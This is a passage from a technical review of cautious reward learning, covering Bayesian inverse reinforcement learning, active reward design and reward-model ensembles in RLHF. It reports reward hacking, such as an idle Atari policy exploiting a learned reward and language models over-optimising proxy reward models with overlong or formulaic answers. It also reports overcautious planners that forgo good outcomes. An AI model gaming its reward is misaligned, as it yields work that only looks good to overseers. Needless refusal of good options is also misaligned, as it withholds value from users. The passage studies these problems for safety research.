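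A programmer could try to cover familiar-looking hazards by making the prior even broader, with an independent weight for every cell. The planner would then be as uncertain about the reward of the puddle with the cable in it as about that of lava, but it would be just as uncertain about every new patch of dirt. With enough samples, a planner that takes the minimum sampled reward at each step would give nearly the same low value to every cell it had no evidence about. It would choose the route with the fewest such cells, even if one of them was lava.

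## What does the caution cost, and can asking people questions reduce it?

A robot that avoids everything its candidate rewards disagree about will also avoid some good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this objection to their own method in 2017, writing that a risk-averse robot stays away from lava but "also avoids potentially good things, like a giant pot of gold". Lavaland's prior allowed for both wonderful and terrible terrain, but a worst-case planner responds only to the possibility that terrain is terrible.

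In the two-route example, the short route scores 5 higher than the long one under nine of Rob's ten candidate rewards and 16 lower under the tenth. A cautious Rob takes the long route. If one of the nine is right, he loses 5 on every trip, or 500 over a hundred trips.

In Liampas's 2023 gridworld study, the cautious planners sometimes stayed close to the starting cell, where they were sure of the reward, instead of heading for the goal. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and warns that a heavy variance penalty could even make an agent choose a harmful action if the harm is certain. Suppose one action is worth exactly −10, and another is worth 5 on average with a variance of 25. If the penalty equals the variance, the second action scores −20, so the agent takes the first. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car with the same problem, which never merges. Raising λ makes such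 a car less cautious, but only by exposing it to more of the bad cases.

### Why avoiding something teaches the robot nothing about it

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can find out whether new terrain is good by crossing it, because it receives the reward. Rob never sees the true reward, so if he crosses the terrain, he learns how it affects his wheels but still doesn't know what Alice thinks of it.

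Rob can only learn from Alice whether she minds him crossing the terrain. She might complain if she saw him cross, but if he always takes the long route, she has nothing to complain about and may not realise that he is avoiding ground she would be happy for him to use. His posterior for the terrain therefore doesn't change, and he keeps taking the detour.

He could ask her. If Alice answers truthfully and Rob then takes the better route, the example looks like this.

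| Rob's choice | Average over the candidates | Worst candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | −5.1 | −24 |
| Long route | −8 | −8 |
| Ask, then take the better route | −3.5 | −8 |

Asking improves the average by 1.6 over the short route and by 4.5 over the long one. It doesn't improve the worst case, because if the tenth candidate is right, Rob takes the long route anyway. A strict worst-case planner would therefore not give up any reward to ask, even though it would otherwise take the long route and so has the most to gain on average. A planner that maximises CVaR at α = 0.8 would give up some reward, since asking raises its CVaR from −8 to −5.5, but at α = 0.9 or above this benefit disappears.

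A cautious robot therefore needs a separate rule for deciding when to ask questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to handling badly specified objectives, but their paper didn't test this.

### How much a policy might be losing

One such rule is based on how much a policy could be losing. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) defines a policy's loss under a candidate reward as the value of the best policy under that candidate minus the value of the policy itself. In the two-route example, the short route loses 0 under nine candidates and 16 under the tenth, while the long route loses 5 under the nine and 0 under the tenth. Unlike the worst-case value, this measure counts a missed pot of gold as a loss.

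Their method puts an upper limit on the loss with VaR, which for losses is the number that the loss stays at or below with probability α. The program

1. samples candidate rewards by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning,
2. computes the policy's loss under each of them,
3. sorts the losses from smallest to largest, and
4. reads off the loss slightly beyond position αN in the list, where N is the number of samples.

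The extra margin in the last step allows for sampling error. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.95, the program takes the 1,916th loss instead of the 1,900th, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the limit is high enough. That calculation assumes the samples are independent, but draws from a Markov chain are not. It also accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the posterior itself is wrong.

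Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grids with eight terrains, where they knew the true reward. After one demonstration, the limit at α = 0.95 averaged 0.94, and the true loss was below it 98 per cent of the time. An earlier formula by Syed and Schapire gave a limit of 142.59 from the same demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. With the weights scaled as they were and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy on these grids can lose more than 10, so the older limit is useless here.

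The result depends on how reliable the program assumes the demonstrator to be. When the demonstrator took a random action 20 per cent of the time but the program assumed near-perfect demonstrations, the limit was often below the true loss.

A driving simulation shows why a limit that accounts for the evidence is less likely to be overcautious than an absolute worst case. Brown and Niekum gave a program one demonstration of a driver changing lanes at random without hitting anything, then had it rank three policies.

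| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case limit on loss | VaR limit on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case limit assumes the most damaging reward weights possible, regardless of the demonstration. It ranks the safe policy as the most dangerous because that policy's use of the lanes differs most from the demonstrator's. The VaR limit uses only rewards that are plausible given the demonstration, and it ranks the policies correctly.

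### When the cautious check is wrong

In the Bayesian REX paper, Brown and colleagues applied a similar check to Atari games, using a policy's value instead of its loss. The program computed each policy's value under 200,000 candidate rewards and reported the average and the fifth percentile, which is the VaR at α = 0.95. The researchers compared both numbers with the real game score, which the program had no access to, for each policy, including one that does nothing.

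| Game | Policy | Average | Fifth percentile | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout | Best partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Agent trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the check revealed a policy that exploits the learned reward. A player who does nothing survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps, while the best partly trained agent lasts about 3,000 steps. Averaged over the candidate rewards, an idle step was worth about 0.001, which added up to the highest average return in the table. At the fifth percentile, an idle step was worth about −0.016, which added up to a large negative return. A planner would have picked the idle policy if it chose by the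 average, but the best trained agent if it chose by the fifth percentile.

The same rule fails in Breakout. A planner choosing by the average would have picked an agent that scored 401, while one choosing by the fifth percentile would have picked an agent that scored 41. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so no demonstrator had reached the upper layers of bricks, and some candidate reward functions treated hitting them as bad. As in the pot of gold example, caution would have ruled out a good outcome, here lowering the score by nine tenths. The fifth percentile didn't expose the idle policy very clearly either, since the idle policy's value was 1.0 and the weakest trained agent's was 0.5.

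Brown and colleagues then added two runs to the twelve original demonstrations and ran the inference again. They ranked the run from the agent that scored 401 above all twelve and the run from the idle policy below them.

| Breakout policy, after the two extra runs | Average | Fifth percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained agent | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Agent trained on the most probable reward | 606.8 | 289.1 |
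| Do nothing | −5.0 | −13.5 |

With the two extra runs, both measures rank the best policy first and the idle one last, which removes the unwarranted caution and enthusiasm. But the researchers picked those runs, so the experiment doesn't show that a program would have chosen to ask about them.

### Choosing the question

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) automates that choice for a designer who writes reward functions. In its example, Alice wants an assistant that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight leg. She adjusts her reward until the assistant picks the best flight on the training list, a $7 nonstop, without noticing that she left out the penalty for overnight legs. Ordinary IRD learns from her reward only that the $7 flight is the best on that list, not how she would rank the others.

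In the active version, Alice sees a small set of reward functions, called a query, and picks the one that leads to the best choice on the training list. Both functions in the example ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice picks the second, so if the flights are otherwise alike, avoiding the overnight leg is worth more than $2 to her. The method can learn this because she has to compare two flights she would never have booked.

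The program picks the query with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over candidates of H(answer if that candidate is true)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The first term favours questions whose answer the program can't predict. The second discounts questions whose answer is unpredictable only because Alice would be torn. Suppose Rob could ask Alice to choose between a reward function that sends him over the unfamiliar terrain and one that sends him round it. Under nine of the ten candidates, she would choose the first, so the gain is 0.47 bits if she never makes mistakes. If she would give the same answer under all ten, the gain would be zero. It would also be zero if the two routes were equally good under every candidate, because she would choose at random.

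The researchers tested the method on flight lists and on a 10×10 grid with twenty hot or cold objects, measuring how much reward the agent lost in 100 new settings. Even random queries from small sets beat ordinary IRD after five questions, and queries the program chose for their information gain did much better. A second type of query, in which Alice sets the weights of a few features while the program fixes the rest, also worked well. It recovered a reward function with hundreds of interaction terms from answers about simple linear ones. But when the program wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it assigned high confidence to a wrong answer.

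A program simulated Alice's answers with exactly the error rate used in the inference, so the test is weak evidence about real designers. The agent also planned for the average reward, so the experiment measured the benefit of questions but not the reward lost to caution. Like ordinary IRD, the method can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training.

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the reward alike, even uncertainty that would never change what the robot does. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead have the robot ask about the states where its current policy could lose the most. The robot finds the best policy for the most probable reward, computes the VaR of that policy's loss from every possible starting state, and asks the demonstrator what to do in the state with the highest VaR. It adds the answer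 to the demonstrations and repeats until the highest VaR falls below a limit the user has set, such as 5 per cent of the best achievable value.

One small grid has yellow, green and blue cells among the white ones. An older method, which places its questions where the best action is least certain, puts its second question next to a blue cell. The route from there has to cross blue whatever the answer, so the question doesn't help. The risk-aware method places a question next to a yellow cell, where the answer can change the route.

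On random 8×8 grids, the method reduced the loss faster than the older method or random questions. The demonstrator can also mark the good and bad parts of a run the robot shows. For these questions, a method that maximises information gain learned more per question, but it took about 14 minutes to choose each one, compared with a hundredth of a second for the first method. The first method's advantage over random questions was modest when features were dense and larger when informative places were rare. On a grid with a barrier and sparse rewards, random questions needed about 3.5 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss close to zero.

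The researchers also had the method learn where to put a vase or a spoon on a crowded table. It considered 50 random arrangements and asked about the one where its placement might be furthest off. Its errors were smaller than when the questions were chosen at random, and the VaR limit stayed above the actual worst error. The demonstrations were synthetic, but the researchers checked the learned rewards on a real robot arm.

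The stopping rule has the same weakness that Brown and Niekum found in 2017. If the program assumes the demonstrator is more reliable than they are, the limit on the loss will be too low and the robot will stop asking questions too early. It will also stop too early if none of its candidate reward functions penalises a hazard, because its estimate of the loss will then leave that hazard out.

### Do real people give useful answers?

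The strongest evidence that people can supply better information comes from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment and a program combines them. The robot asks no questions, but the designer's work resembles answering several easy ones. The researchers recruited 30 people online for a grid-world task and 60 for a task with a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Each participant used sliders to set the reward weights, both for all the environments together and for each one separately.

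Across the two tasks, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51 per cent less time on average than writing one reward for all of them, and the resulting behaviour lost 70 per cent less reward in new environments. Some of that gain could have come from the Bayesian inference, so the researchers also applied it to the rewards people had written for all the environments together. The separate rewards still did better.

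The advantage was largest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains, the trade-offs were easy with either method, and with all five, each environment was as hard as the whole task. The participants also had an easier job than Alice. The researchers showed them the path the robot should take, so they only had to find weights that produced it, whereas a real designer must first work out what the robot should do. Like the flight-booking assistant, the robot planned with the average reward instead of hedging, and the kitchen arm in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) did not hedge either.

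### Hedging until the answers arrive

Liampas's study is unusual in combining questions with a cautious planner. The method, risk-averse batch active inverse reward design, comes from a fellowship project described in a forum post and a preprint. The robot collects the environments it encounters into a batch. The program then chooses one query with high expected information gain over the whole batch, and the designer answers it separately for each environment. Until the answers arrive, the robot plans cautiously with the posterior from the previous batch. This suits unanticipated hazards such as lava, because nobody can answer questions about them before the robot has encountered them.

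With a single training environment, the agent came close to the best possible behaviour after about 50 queries but never reached it. With batches of ten environments, one query was enough, though it required ten answers. The variety of environments seems to have mattered more than the number of questions. Asking for a single answer for a whole batch failed because the posterior never converged to one reward function.

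The study is much weaker evidence that caution helps. Caution reduced the agent's reward until it had learned the true reward function. The cautious planner's advantage was a lower variance over the posterior, roughly half the other planner's in the test with new features, but its variance penalty is meant to reduce that variance. Liampas did not report how often either planner ran into something catastrophic, so the experiment doesn't show whether caution prevented catastrophes.

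The test with new features is the most relevant to unanticipated hazards. Each of six batches introduced features that had been zero in all earlier batches, and the agent reached the best possible behaviour after about 40 updates of its posterior. But each batch provided ten updates, so by then the agent had seen only four batches. Some features had never appeared, so it shouldn't have been able to learn their weights.

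A likely explanation is that the true reward came from a finite list. The study used the code of *Active Inverse Reward Design*, whose experiments drew the candidate rewards at random in advance, a million of them in most tests. Hardly any two entries on such a list share the same weights for the first dozen features, so an agent that has worked out those weights has also identified the entry and its weight for lava. A real designer's opinion of lava does not follow from her opinion of grass in this way. If this explanation is right, the speed of adaptation in the experiment is weak evidence of how quickly an agent would adapt to new features.

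Another limitation was that a program with access to the true reward answered every query. Liampas points out that a person would find it hard to judge a reward function from its weights.

A simpler design makes asking for help one of the robot's ordinary actions. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), agents learned several reward models and planned for the unfavourable ones. These agents asked for help in unfamiliar situations when it was available, and almost never asked when it was not. A worst-case planner has a reason to ask if the reward for asking is known and acceptable, just as Rob has a reason to take the long route. It needs no separate rule for valuing information. But someone has to be available to help, and the robot will ask again next time unless it also updates its posterior on what that person does.

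## Does hedging across several learned reward models prevent reward hacking?

Developers also train chatbots on human preferences, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model is a proxy for the raters' preferences, and a language model trained on it for long enough tends to find responses whose scores are too high. This form of reward hacking is also called over-optimisation. Typically the learned score keeps rising, while the quality that raters would see improves for a while and then falls.

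Bayesian REX samples only the weights in the last layer of its network, and sampling all the weights of a large reward model would take far too much computation. Researchers instead train several reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different random seed, and use this ensemble in place of a posterior.

### Five scores for one response

The training program has to combine the ensemble's scores into one number. It can use their mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus c times their variance, where a larger c penalizes disagreement more. In this made-up case, five reward models score three responses to one prompt, and c is 0.5.

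| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Off-topic answer | 6.0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.1 | −1.47 |
| Long answer that misses the question | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the good one because one model scores the off-topic answer far too high. The other two rules reverse that order. All three rules still rank the long answer first, because every model overrates it by about the same amount, leaving little disagreement to penalise. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of each kind of error.

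The minimum works like the per-step rule in Lavaland, with a whole response as the step. It also has the same zero-point problem, because comparisons tell a reward model only how far apart two responses to a prompt are. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. (Their printed formula adds the term to a quantity that training maximises, which would push the sums away from zero, so the sign is presumably a misprint.)

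### Two tests in 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a remedy for over-optimisation in RLHF. It used a set-up from Gao and others in which a large "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, replaces the human raters. The researchers labelled pairs of responses with the gold model and trained an ensemble of five much smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against the ensemble and graded the result with the gold model. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree with one another about that often.

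They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. They used n up to 12,500. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, changes the language model itself.

With best-of-n sampling, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to over-optimisation. With clean labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model. The mean did about as well as the cautious rules in this case, so much of that gain came from having five models rather than from caution. With flipped labels, ensembles raised the score by up to about 75 per cent, but the mean over-optimised.

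Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it, but stopped it only when the researchers added a small penalty for drifting away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, and performance suffered.

The randomly flipped labels in this set-up favour ensembles. They have no pattern, so they don't push all five models towards the same kind of bad response, whereas human raters who like long answers would.

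Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from real people for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The third task was writing summaries that stay true to the source. The researchers also varied how much the ensemble members had in common. Most ensembles start from one pretrained network and differ only in the seed for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. Eisenstein and colleagues instead pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

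On held-out data similar to their training data, the 25 reward models performed almost equally well. The largest ones agreed with the raters on 71.4 per cent of the summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8. On new responses they differed, just as Rob's candidate rewards differ over lava. In the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. The reward models also disagreed more as a language model was trained to score well on one of them.

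Ensembles of five reward models outperformed single models, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds outperformed those with only different fine-tuning seeds. Language models still exploited weaknesses that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and the assistant overused formulaic answer formats. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using the minimum score worked worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation, although the minimum had worked well for Coste and colleagues and a per-step minimum had worked best in Lavaland. The minimum may have done worse because, with five similar models, the lowest score often reflects one model's random error, which has little effect on the median.

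### Cheaper ensembles share more

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), for example, puts three small output layers on one shared network instead of training three full reward models. In a PPO test with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this did about as well as the full ensemble, and both beat a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other variants. One comparison found that ensembles whose members each have their own small adjustments throughout the network resist reward hacking better than ensembles with only separate output layers. Another approach averages the weights of several reward models into a single model, which smooths out individual errors but leaves no disagreement to penalise.

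Sharing a network saves computation but reduces the diversity that helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. A gold-model experiment may not reveal this loss, since its labels come from another neural network rather than from people, who have their own habits.

### Dividing by disagreement

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, presents a remedy for RLHF but tests it on grids and simulated robots, without a language model or a reward model learned from comparisons. The agent keeps five estimates of the long-run value of each action, and three simulated annotators each give a noisy reward for it. The method combines the standard deviation of the five estimates, σₘ, with that of the three annotations, σₕ. At the paper's settings, an action with mean estimated value μ gets the score

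μ / (1 + σₘ + σₕ)

An action worth 4 keeps its score if there is no disagreement, and drops to about 1.8 if the two deviations add up to 1.25.

Division gives misleading scores when values are negative, a case that Singha's proofs about the score do not cover. In the two-route example, the short route averages −5.1 with a standard deviation of about 6.6 across the ten candidates, so its score would be about −0.7. The long route has no uncertainty and stays at −8. Rob's uncertainty would make the dangerous route look better. Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem.

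The grids have a goal worth +10 and traps that add +4 per visit to the reward the agent sees but lower the true reward. In the last 100 runs on the 10×10 grid, a standard agent visited traps 4,289.5 times and Singha's agent visited them 274 times, 93.6 per cent fewer. Three conservative methods did no better than the standard agent. Another table in the paper lists 141 and 10 visits for what seems to be the same test.

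The agent may also have avoided the traps without doing the task. About 2.7 trap visits per run add 11, and 80 steps at −0.1 each subtract 8, which leaves about 3. The reported mean reward is 1.23, which is too low to include the +10 from the goal. (The same arithmetic comes within about 2 points of the standard agent's 165.9.) On the 6×6 grid, the reported true return of −4.0 is exactly the penalty for 40 steps without reaching the goal. The agent's observed return there was 9.1, about what it would collect by going straight to the goal, and it is hard to see how both figures describe the same runs. They differ by 13.1, but the paper gives the gap as 3.2.

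The simulation also reveals where the traps are, because one annotator's noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 at a trap and 0.2 elsewhere. An unforeseen hazard would not come with this signal. The most informative result is therefore from a version that used only the five value estimates, which cut trap visits on the small grid from 16.2 per run to 4. But those estimates all learn from the same faulty reward, and Singha reports that their disagreement fades as the agent becomes familiar with the trap. Their disagreement reflects uncertainty about how much of that reward an action will earn, not about whether the reward is correct.

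On two simulated walking robots, Singha's agent kept its return near that of a reference policy trained with a penalty for jerky movement. Standard agents scored far higher than the reference, about 350 against 110 on one robot, which the paper interprets as exploiting the simulator. An agent that simply learned more slowly would also have stayed near the reference.

### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

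*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a list of candidate rewards. The method starts from a proxy reward and a reference policy, such as a language model before RLHF, and rescales the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference policy's behaviour. The plausible rewards are all those with the same mean and standard deviation over that behaviour and a chosen correlation r with the proxy. These rewards can take any value in states the reference policy never visits.

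Within the reference policy's territory, every plausible reward is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. An imaginary opponent picks the remainder that hurts the policy most, by making it low wherever the policy acts more often than the reference does. The result has a formula:

worst value = r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the policy's average proxy reward. χ² measures how far the policy's behaviour has shifted from the reference, as the average squared ratio of their visit frequencies, minus 1. The difference χ² − P² is the part of this shift that the proxy does not account for.

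Suppose a language model gives four kinds of answer equally often, with proxy scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and r is 0.4.

| Policy | P | χ² | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, all four kinds equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both kinds that score +1, equally often | 1 | 1 | +0.40 |
| Only one kind that scores +1 | 1 | 3 | −0.90 |

Both trained policies earn the same proxy reward, but the one that concentrates on a single kind of answer risks a low true reward if the proxy has overrated that kind. The formula favours the policy that spreads its answers across several kinds. It also gives the reference policy a value of zero under every plausible reward, which makes that policy the reference point in the sense used for Lavaland.

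Liu and colleagues compared a policy trained on this formula with ORPO, a 2025 method by Laidlaw and others that maximises the proxy minus a penalty on the square root of χ². They tested both in simulations of motorway merging, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and tomato watering, and in an RLHF task where a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy for one with 8 billion. The worst-case scores below leave out behaviour that the reference policy never showed.

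| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, reference | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
| True reward, ORPO | −666 | −12.8 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| True reward, max-min | −750 | −11.0 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Worst case, ORPO | −19,600 | −5.3 million | −27.5 | −1.51 | −1.84 |
| Worst case, max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −1.37 | −0.10 |

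(Only the true rewards for insulin are in thousands.)

The max-min policy had a better worst case than ORPO in all five tasks, as expected of a policy trained on that score, although a more thoroughly trained ORPO variant beat it in the tomato task. ORPO earned more true reward than the max-min policy in three of the five tasks. In the pandemic task, however, ORPO earned less true reward than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under the paper's definition, while the max-min policy earned more than the reference policy.

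All the worst-case scores in the table are negative, while the reference policy scores zero by construction. The reference policy is therefore better than any of these policies by the method's own criterion, so training fell short of the optimum. The max-min policies still earned more true reward than the reference in every task, and the true reward function was evidently much milder than the one the opponent chose.

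A version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights, did better. Its worst case over such rewards was 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. When Liu and colleagues replaced the features with those of the true reward, some of which training had left out, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

The max-min policy's performance depends heavily on the choice of r. In the traffic task, it earned less true reward than the reference at seven of the nine values tried. The researchers picked the value with the best worst-case score, which gave one of the two good settings without using the true reward. They note that ORPO was tuned using the true reward, which a designer would not have, so its lead in the table is partly due to that tuning.

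In the RLHF task, the researchers also tried an ensemble, which scored 16.12, only slightly above the reference. It averaged five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, so the models had little diversity, and averaging them added no caution. The result is therefore weak evidence about cautious ensembles.

### How far is an ensemble a posterior?

A posterior weighs each candidate reward function by its prior probability and by how well it explains the evidence. An ensemble has no explicit prior. Each member fits the comparisons about as well as training allows, and the differences between members come from random seeds. In Lavaland, the programmer's broad prior guaranteed that the candidates would differ on unseen terrain. Five networks with the same architecture, the same training data and often the same pretraining may not differ there. Triest's linear cost models gave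 nearly identical maps for a similar reason.

A larger and more varied ensemble would fix only some of the shared errors. If raters favour longer responses, every reward model that explains their choices will score longer responses higher, and more comparisons would concentrate an exact posterior further on such models. This error comes from assuming that raters choose only on quality, which is like trusting Alice's judgement about a lawn with hidden sprinklers.

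These experiments support the narrower finding from the gridworlds and PG-BROIL that a cautious rule helps when at least one candidate reward scores the hazard correctly. The clearest case is Coste and colleagues' runs with flipped labels, where the cautious rules still worked well and the mean did not. The results give less reason to expect that candidates will disagree about hazards in general, because in the small experiments the disagreement often came from a hand-written prior.

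Language models also search much harder than Rob. Suppose all five reward models badly overrate one response in 100,000. When choosing the best of 16 responses, the sample would include such a response for about one prompt in 6,000. With 12,500 responses, it would include one for about one prompt in eight. Coste and colleagues saw no decline even at 12,500, so in their set-up such responses must have been rarer or less harmful. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, as did the one Liu and colleagues used in 2026, and a much more capable model might find shared errors that these could not.
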